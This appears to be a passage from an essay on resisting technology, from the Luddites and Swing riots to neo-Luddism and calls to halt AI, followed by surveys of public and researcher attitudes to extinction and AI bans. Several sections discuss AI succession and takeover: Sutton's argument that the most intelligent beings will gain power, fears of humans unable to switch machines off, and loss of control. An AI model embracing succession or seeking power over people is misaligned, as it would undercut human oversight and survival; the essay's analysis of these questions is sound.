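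The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, and knitters worked in scattered cottages, often on frames they rented from the hosier, so strikes were hard to organise. Breaking the frames stopped the work, kept strikebreakers from taking over, and cost the owner money. Miners in the Northumberland coalfield had used the same method in the 1740s, when they burned pit-head machinery and won a sizeable pay rise, though they had nothing against the machinery itself. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which only factories could use.

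This reading fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, and Hobsbawm himself distinguishes bargaining from hostility to machines that replaced workers. But some attacks in Nottinghamshire don't fit it. An 1812 reward poster reports that masked men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, although his workers certified that he paid the full price and they had no complaint. They may have signed to please him, but the magistrate also admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks.

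Luddites also used peaceful methods. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* mentions petitions, public protests and letters to officials. The proclamation itself, from December 1811, threatens death to anyone who informs on the frame-breakers.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Spain and Portugal in 1808. According to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*, an Act of 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. The Victorian Web quotes a complaint in Parliament that magistrates' spies had incited people to violence near Manchester. But in April 1812 some Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner, and the following January the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for his murder. In 1816 a group destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's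 factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, so the town lost the factory but the machines remained in use elsewhere in the country.

### Whether the machines made workers better off

A Manchester handbill of March 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", argued against the Luddites that machinery made cloth cheaper, so people would buy more of it and there would be more work for everyone. The handbill compared machine-breakers to ferrymen who had rioted over a new bridge across the Thames, and asked what right a few people had to complain when everyone else gained.

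*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up well-paid work at hand looms. Then employers adopted power looms, and between 1806 and 1820 hand-loom weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) argues that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s had made it worth developing a machine to save their labour.

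The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind and added a chapter to his main book saying so. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. They explain how machinery can reduce the demand for labour by distinguishing what the average worker produces from what one more worker would add. Suppose ten people weave 100 metres of cloth a day by hand, and two people with power looms can weave 150. Output per worker rises from 10 metres to 75. But if two people are enough to mind the looms, a third would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer good wages to attract one.

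Weavers were only part of the workforce. For the British economy as a whole, Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares the growth of output per worker with that of the average real wage:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If wages had kept up with output in the first period, they would have been about 30 per cent higher in 1840 than they were. A Luddite who was 20 in 1811 would have been 49 by then. In Allen's explanation, the new technology increased the demand for capital and roughly doubled the rate of profit. Owners reinvested their profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose with output.

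The economist Gregory Clark disputes these figures and thinks workers gained more than anyone else. Allen finds Clark's estimates unconvincing. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that economists have disagreed about average wages in this period, but say nobody can dispute that weavers' wages collapsed.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the later recovery differently from Allen. They argue that industry created many new tasks for people after about 1850, and that workers gained more power to claim a share of the proceeds. Before 1832, fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote. If Allen is right, workers mostly had to wait for investment to catch up, but fighting was more reasonable if power mattered as much as Acemoglu and Johnson think.

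The hand-loom weavers were not foolish about their own interests. The best objection to their resistance concerns later generations. Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, and permanently stopping the machines would probably have prevented that. Everyone might have been better off if employers had introduced the looms more slowly or compensated the weavers who were displaced. But the later rise in wages is weak evidence that AI will eventually raise wages too, because it happened while machines still needed people. An AI that could also do the new tasks that machines create would not need them. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that people did, nobody would need labour.

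### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best statistical evidence that machines caused unrest comes from farming. Labourers traditionally earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain with flails to separate it from the husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the unrest grew into more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Many of the threatening letters sent during the unrest were signed with the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

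In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with at least one.

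This doesn't yet show that the machines caused the riots. For example, farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their workers' anger. Before 1830 these parishes had about as many riots as others, but in 1830–32 they had fewer. If soil affected riots only through the machines, this difference shows that the machines caused unrest.

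By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.4 more riots. The figure is so large partly because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records missed the same share of machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and each real machine caused roughly 0.7 riots.

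The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near industrial towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families once kept animals. These comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive, fit the history of spinning, in which protests stopped once people could find work at the looms.

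### What machine-breaking achieved

Soldiers put down the Swing riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19. Yet Hobsbawm thinks these helpless labourers may have been the most effective machine-breakers of all. They soon lost the wage rises they had won, but the threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. An earlier working paper of the threshing study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades and that patenting slowed too. The published article omits these findings, so they deserve less weight.

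Some farmers in Wiltshire also helped the labourers by leaving their threshing machines out for the crowd to destroy. So many magistrates advised people to stop using the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. Hobsbawm admits that we can't tell how much of the success was due to the rioters and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines.

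Machine-breaking also delayed the spread of machines for finishing cloth in Wiltshire after 1802, but it could not stop industrialisation. One reason for its failures, according to Hobsbawm, is that employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and few people objected. By the time trade was bad and people were angry, other workers had learned to run the machines, and the hand workers could no longer stop production by refusing to work.

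Resistance sometimes delayed a particular machine in a particular place. Opponents of superintelligence have a harder task, because it could affect people everywhere even if only one country built it.

### From particular machines to technology itself

Employers could have satisfied many of the Luddites by paying the old price for their work, but some of the Luddites' 20th-century admirers made demands that no employer could meet.

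Members of the French group CLODO, who said they worked in data processing, attacked computer companies and government offices between 1980 and 1983, mainly around Toulouse. In January 1983 they set off three explosive charges at a government computer centre, causing 30 million francs of damage. They never seriously hurt anyone, and the police never identified them. They objected to what governments and employers did with computers, especially surveillance, and did not think society could go back to living without computers. But they also called computers perverted from the beginning, which suggests that better uses would not have satisfied them. They claimed to have caused substantial delays, but they did not stop the spread of computers in France.

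In her neo-Luddite manifesto of 1990, Chellis Glendinning asked people to judge a technology by its effects on communities, politics and nature, not only by its usefulness to the person who buys it. This principle is reasonable and does not condemn all technology. Glendinning wanted new technologies, provided they were local in scale and promoted freedom. But few people who depended on electricity or modern medicine would have accepted her plan to dismantle existing technologies.

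Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the Luddites and one of the two main founders of neo-Luddism, smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage in 1995. The same year he bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, $1,000 that by 2020 industrial civilisation would suffer a currency collapse, a war between rich and poor, and environmental disasters. The judge they had chosen ruled for Kelly. The ruling counts against Sale's forecast, but not against all his criticisms of computers.

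Ted Kaczynski, the bomber, went much further than Glendinning or Sale. The *Washington Post* printed his *Industrial Society and Its Future* in 1995 after he offered to stop killing if it was published. In it, he argued that nobody could keep the good parts of modern technology and get rid of the bad, so the whole system had to go. The rioters who spared small spinning jennies had assumed that people could separate the two.

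Kaczynski's violence won him readers, but it probably harmed his cause. The police arrested him in April 1996, days before neo-Luddites met at a Quaker meeting hall in Ohio for a congress whose manifesto, largely Sale's work, rejected violence. Since then, opponents have found it easy to associate peaceful critics of technology with a murderer. This doesn't show that Kaczynski's arguments were wrong, but his belief that his theory entitled him to kill strangers is a good reason not to trust his judgement.

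### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the bombings murderous, yet he took seriously a passage in which Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions until they depended on the machines too much to switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar worry 25 years later in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Joy was also replying to Moravec, whose forecast that robots would succeed us alarmed him.

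Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. A small group might misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation. The technologies might also produce microbes or robots that copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He therefore wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, under international inspection and with a professional oath like the one doctors take.

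Joy worried most that a small group could do the work with little equipment, but this also makes his remedy hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find the work. The legal scholar John McGinnis made this objection to bans on advanced AI in 2010, and added that governments would press scientists to break their oath. He preferred to speed up work on safe AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether we should tell cancer patients that we were cancelling research into new treatments because somebody might misuse it. That is a good argument against giving up genetic engineering altogether, but a weaker one against giving up particular experiments, which is closer to what Joy proposed.

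John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how people use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision for extrapolating from the machines and ignoring the social forces that shape them. Joy could accept this criticism, since an agreement to relinquish research would be one of those forces.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The argument that nobody can stop AI is usually left vague, but Richard Sutton has stated a version in four steps. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it roughly like this:

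1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed us. So even if every step of his argument is right, we can't tell from it whether we will be replaced or transformed.

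The first premise is true but too weak for Sutton's argument. People who disagree about how to run the world can still agree to prohibit one thing, as rival governments did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He needs the stronger claim that people will never agree to stop superintelligence, or will never manage to enforce such an agreement.

The second premise is plausible if research continues. Engineers may not need to understand intelligence, since they already train systems whose workings they can't fully explain. But if a ban stopped the research, the discovery might never come, so the second premise depends on restraint failing, which the first premise was supposed to establish.

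There is also good reason to believe that machines could pass the human level. Chess programs kept improving after they matched the world champion, and a computer can be larger than a human brain. Whether researchers will build such machines is again partly a choice.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Intelligence brings power to those who want it and are free to pursue it, so a system without ambitions of its own might remain a tool. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees largely because we are cleverer, but the cleverest people do not run the world, and many physicists work for politicians who could not understand their research. Sutton could reply that among many systems, the ambitious ones will gain influence. Hendrycks makes a similar argument from natural selection, but he concludes that we should change the conditions of the competition.

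If each of the four premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that all four were true. That is high for such an enormous event, but it does not make the event inevitable.

The best defence of Sutton's claim is that it covers only what happens "eventually". A worldwide halt with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. But better enforcement could lower the yearly risk, and a halt that failed after 50 years would still have given people 50 years to prepare.

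### Technologies that people have held back

In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The suspension held until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. When the feared accidents didn't happen, regulators relaxed the rules, and by 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Researchers had little to gain by breaking the suspension because it lasted only months, and they could have lost their reputations and grants.

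Human cloning seemed close after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Many countries banned it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But few people wanted a cloned child, and the method was dangerous. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported that they had transferred 79 cloned monkey embryos to surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Human cloning is therefore weak evidence that people can give up something they badly want.

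Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In 2018, three years after an international summit had called such work irresponsible, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. The world had not noticed his small team's work until then. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm survived, but one violation was enough to produce edited children. If a technology could kill everyone, a single violation of a norm against it might do so.

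Joy cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned an entire class of weapons since 1975, as a precedent for relinquishment. Most countries seem to have obeyed it, but it has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because officials thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear bombs.

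Nuclear power shows that voters can reject a technology that works. Austrians narrowly voted in 1978 not to open a nuclear plant that their government had already built. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while France and China kept building them. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants replaced some of the reactors. If the estimate is right, Germany's resistance to nuclear power succeeded but was probably a mistake.

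| Technology | Who could build it | How visible the work was | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Trained biologists in ordinary laboratories | Fairly visible, through grants and publications | Small | A short pause, then rules |
| Human cloning | Specialised laboratories | Easy to hide at first, harder after a birth | Small | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | A small team with access to a fertility clinic | Easy to hide | Fame for the scientist | At least one violation |
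| Biological weapons | Governments, perhaps small groups | Easy to hide | Possibly large in a war | A ban with serious cheating |
| Nuclear power | Governments and large companies | Very visible | Little from secrecy | Stopped in some countries only |
| Superintelligence | A few companies at first, perhaps many later | Large data centres are visible, but their software is not | Potentially enormous | Undecided |

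### How far AI resembles these cases

Of these technologies, nuclear power is the most like AI in what it takes to build. The most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find these data centres, but they would also have to know what the computers were doing, because a company could use the same building to design medicines or to train a superintelligence. Biological weapons inspectors have the same difficulty with a factory that could make either vaccines or anthrax.

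If researchers find cheaper ways to train AI, developing it could become more like gene editing, which a small team can do in secret. A ban would then need much more intrusive inspections. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to act while AI development still depends on rare chips. Hand workers similarly had their best chance of resisting machines before others learned to run them.

The largest difference between the recombinant DNA pause and a ban on superintelligence is the gain from cheating. A company that broke the pause might have published a paper a few months early. A government that secretly built an obedient superintelligence might gain power over every other country. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any superintelligence built with current methods would kill its makers too. Rivals who believed this would have much less reason to cheat than rivals who thought they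 could control the machine. So whether a ban would hold depends partly on whether governments can agree about the danger.

Nuclear weapons are an encouraging comparison because their military value is clear, yet only nine countries have them. Many more could build them, but treaties, inspections and alliances have persuaded most governments to do without. These measures have not stopped every country, however, and a ban on superintelligence might have to hold everywhere.

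No technology in the table had both great commercial and great military value and was still restrained worldwide. That is a reason to doubt that a long halt to AI development would hold. It does not show that a halt is impossible, because governments have rarely tried to stop such a technology before it existed.

### Why "it will happen" does not mean "it should"

Even if Sutton is right that succession is certain, that does not make it good, and neither does the appeal to evolution. Every person now alive will die, but we don't conclude that death is desirable or that doctors should stop treating patients. The Swing rioters could not have stopped industrialisation, but that didn't make their hunger good.

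If nobody can prevent something, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and campaigners should put their effort elsewhere. But people may still have a duty to delay it or influence its form. Even if some superintelligence is certain to exist one day, it may be uncertain whether it arrives in five years or fifty, or whether it cares about us.

Predictions about what people will do can also help make themselves true. An engineer who believes superintelligence is coming anyway may join a company building it, and a minister may drop a treaty as hopeless. If enough people reason this way, they will bring about what each thought unavoidable. The Convivial Society, a newsletter about technology, calls it curious that some people who say AI is inevitable use so much wealth and power to impose it. Some of them may only want to build it first or make it safer, which would be consistent with believing it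 inevitable. But a company that says nobody can stop AI while lobbying against laws that would slow it down evidently thinks those laws might work.

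## What surveys and experiments show people want

Governments are more likely to restrain a technology if voters want them to. Austria, for example, left a finished nuclear plant unused because voters opposed it. Pollsters have repeatedly asked people, mostly Americans, whether AI worries them and whether its makers should slow down. Psychologists have asked people how bad they think human extinction would be. Hardly anyone has asked whether a future without human beings would be acceptable if other beings lived well in it.

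### How bad people think extinction would be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because humanity loses its whole future if nobody survives.

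Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes, the smaller of which killed 80 per cent of people, to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

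The researchers randomly gave some participants other versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people, and in another they left people alive but sterile. A third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, participants were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way".

| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people whose main cause is reducing existential risk |
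|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least in the plain version. Killing 80 per cent of eight billion people means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion, so anyone who thinks only about deaths will agree with the majority. But a short reminder about the future doubled the size of the minority in both countries, which suggests that many participants hadn't thought about it before.

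When told that the future would be very good, most people agreed with Parfit. That future belonged to human beings, so the result doesn't show that people care about good lives regardless of who lives them. The researchers also told this group that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture for ever. This wasn't in the reminder, and it may explain part of the increase. Moravec's machines would preserve our knowledge and culture, so we can't tell whether these participants would have accepted them.

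The sterility version is the closest to the peaceful extinction that Shiller recommends. British participants were twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad when nobody died, probably because, with no victims to think about, they could consider what else humanity would lose. The increase among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance. In this version, though, the catastrophe left people unable to have children, whereas Shiller imagines that they would choose not to.

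In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. The same people were lukewarm about the idea that adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone who wants to justify replacing humans by the number of happy machines this would create therefore can't assume that the public already accepts that idea.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good or bad if humanity died out within a century. In the United States, 69 per cent of one sample (185 people) and 66 per cent of another (251 people) said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of a sample in China (143 people). Between 6 and 9 per cent of each sample said it would be good, and the rest said neither. These online samples are small, but the results support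 Panickssery's guess that most people want humanity to continue.

Their reasons may differ from Panickssery's. Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died as reasons. Panickssery prefers her own kind, but someone who mainly regrets the loss of progress might be content with machines that carried it on. Most participants also imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, although on average participants still thought a painless extinction would be bad.

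### Changed humans and uploaded minds

Neither team's main experiments included a scenario where anyone succeeded humanity. Most of the evidence on attitudes to transformation comes from questions about changing individual people. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Widespread use would be bad for society according to 56 per cent, and good according to 13 per cent. But 77 per cent favoured using such implants to help paralysed people move.

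Pew found a similar pattern when it asked people in 20 countries about changing a baby's genes. In the median country, 70 per cent thought this was appropriate to treat a serious disease, and 14 per cent to make the baby more intelligent. So most people seem to think medicine should restore health and go no further. Bostrom and Ord would suspect status quo bias. The polls don't show whether this is right, because Pew did not also ask whether people would object to making babies less intelligent.

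In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported four studies with 952 participants. People who knew a lot of science fiction were more likely to approve of uploading, while people who cared about purity or were more prone to sexual disgust were more likely to condemn it. Familiarity may make uploading less disturbing, in which case opinion would soften as the technology approached. Alternatively, people who already like the idea of leaving their bodies may be drawn to science fiction.

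People can also fear that AI will change us even if no one sets out to redesign us. In a September 2025 Elon University poll, for each of 12 basic human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, more US adults expected AI to do harm than good over the next ten years.

### Slowing, pausing or banning AI

Many Americans say they support banning some kinds of AI, not just slowing its development. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports a survey of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. About seven in ten also supported bans on human-robot hybrids and on humans enhanced with AI. If those answers reflect settled views, most Americans oppose both transforming human beings and building machines that might replace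 them.

The same survey suggests that respondents are not simply hostile to machines. If sentient AI existed, 38 per cent would give it legal rights, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. People can consistently oppose creating a being and still want to protect it once it exists, just as many oppose breeding unwanted puppies but want those already born to be cared for.

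In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or be delayed until it was proven safe and controllable.

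Worry about AI in general is also widespread. In Pew's June 2025 poll, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement in March 2026, and a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But people can be concerned about lost jobs or electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence.

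All these polls were taken before the autumn of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or more. Support for a ban may have risen since, or the panic may have faded without changing many people's views.

### How wording changes the answers

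In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were either very concerned (19 per cent) or somewhat concerned (27 per cent). When another American survey that year asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, about 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, because someone can worry about AI and still think another danger more likely, but quoting either figure alone could give a false impression.

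Coleman and colleagues found a similar contrast between their own samples. In one, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". In another, people ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can easily agree that something matters most when they aren't reminded of what it would displace. Polls about banning AI usually don't mention the medical treatments that a ban might delay, so they may overstate how firmly people support one.

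Answer options can also leave out some opinions. Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) quotes a question that split Americans evenly, 49 per cent to 49. They could call AI "just the latest" in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or call it very different and a threat to people and society. Neither answer would have fitted Moravec, who thought AI was very different and welcomed it. According to Gallup, 71 per cent of people who used generative AI every day chose the reassuring answer. Using AI may have reassured them, or people who were already relaxed about AI may use it more.

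Half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Their answer doesn't show whether they expect those safeguards, so it isn't a forecast. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll from late 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. That is a forecast, but it doesn't show what they want to happen.

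Another weakness of questions about remote futures is that many people have no opinion until someone asks. In an American experiment, about a third of respondents gave their views on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented. Most people know that human beings might die out, but few have considered whether conscious machines would be an adequate substitute.

Coleman and colleagues found that some of these judgements change easily. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it was 9.5 per cent among people who had first answered the same question about the death of one million people in a single city. In another experiment, 568 people estimated the risk of extinction, some of them after 10 to 15 minutes' training in multiplying probabilities by consequences.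 The training lowered the median estimate from 12 to 5 per cent.

Yet neither exercise changed how people ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare. People's priorities may therefore be more stable than their probability estimates, which is a reason to give more weight to what they say they want than to the estimates they offer in support of it.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

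The often repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that 5 per cent was the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. Nearly half gave a chance of 10 per cent or more, which means that well over 5 per cent of them were worried.

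*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next survey, of 2,778 researchers. Each of those who answered the extinction question saw one of three versions:

- Asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", the median researcher said 5 per cent.
- Asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, the median researcher also said 5 per cent.
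- Asked about the same outcome from "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median researcher said 10 per cent.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy us, so destruction through loss of control can't be more probable than destruction by AI in general. Different people answered each version of the question, and many gave round numbers, so small differences between the groups could move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. But the wording may also have helped people imagine how a catastrophe would happen. The 5 per cent figure is the median, though IFLScience called it the mean. The mean was about 16 per cent because some researchers gave very high numbers.

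Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, including one who took part in the survey, object that its framing influenced the answers. The framing also limits what the survey can show about attitudes to successors, because the question about AI's overall effects gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, leaving respondents no way to say that extinction might be good. The extinction question also combined death with disempowerment, so we can't tell whether a worried researcher feared replacement or a handover of control.

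Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent of the same researchers chose slower progress, 38 per cent chose faster, and 27 per cent chose the current speed. So the people who build AI are far less inclined than the public to slow it down. An even larger survey, of 4,260 researchers, by University College London also found them divided about AI's effect on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). That survey took place in summer 2024, before models that reason step by step were released.

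No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans. In online discussions, people sometimes claim that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers think it would be. This figure probably comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction had argued that it would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent that it would be good. He didn't choose those people at random, and people with startling opinions are easier to remember.

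Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relies on similar evidence. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that only a few people in the industry think humans should get out of the way, but they hold very influential positions. He may well be right, because he knows many of them, but this is one man's impression and a much weaker claim than the headline makes.

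### Why people disagree about the risk

If people disagree about AI because they want different things, better evidence will not resolve the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, or a value judgement. They also paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and the two arguments contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82 per cent).

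The disagreements came mostly from different forecasts and claims about causes rather than different values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to fix AI's problems as they appear, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

The guests may not be typical of researchers, let alone of the public. They also left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The study might therefore miss a disagreement about values that neither speaker mentioned. People who argue about whether AI will kill everyone mostly assume that this would be bad, but successionists deny that.

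The podcast's debate about AI companions is more like the debate about successors. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, points to measurements showing that the app makes people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements but questions whether companionship with a machine is what lonely people were missing. Someone could similarly accept that a machine civilisation would be happy and creative but deny that it would continue what we value about human life.

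In a survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't show that learning more would worry them, since people who are already worried have more reason to study safety.

### A questionnaire that would ask both questions

Anthis and Ladak's survey asked the same people about bans on smarter-than-human AI and on enhanced humans. Their answers don't fully show whether they want human beings to stay as they are, because someone may oppose enhancing humans now and still accept that humanity will change over thousands of years. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to say whether it would matter if a new species of humans replaced us, but the results do not seem to have appeared.

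We can't fill the gap by combining separate polls. Suppose 63 per cent of a population would ban smarter-than-human AI, as in Anthis and Ladak's survey, and 69 per cent think human extinction would be bad, as in one of Coleman and colleagues' samples. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlap between those two groups.

| Position | Greatest possible overlap | Least possible overlap |
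|---|---|---|
| Ban AI; extinction would be bad | 63% | 32% |
| Ban AI; extinction would not be bad | 0% | 31% |
| No ban; extinction would be bad | 6% | 37% |
| No ban; extinction would not be bad | 31% | 0% |

The share of people who would resist AI without minding whether humanity lasts could be anywhere from nothing to nearly a third. A better questionnaire would measure it directly:

1. Ask whether people should build AI far more capable than humans as soon as possible, under strict rules, only after meeting stated safety conditions, or never.
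2. Ask everyone to imagine that in a thousand years no human beings of the present kind are left, although nobody killed or forced anyone. Randomly tell them that the world then contains nobody, our enhanced descendants, uploaded human minds, or conscious machines that people built separately.
3. Ask whether bringing this future about would be wrong, permissible, good or a duty, and separately how likely it is.
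4. Put the question about AI first for half of the participants and last for the others, to see whether answering one question affects the other.
5. Repeat the questions some months later, after giving half of the participants the best arguments on each side.

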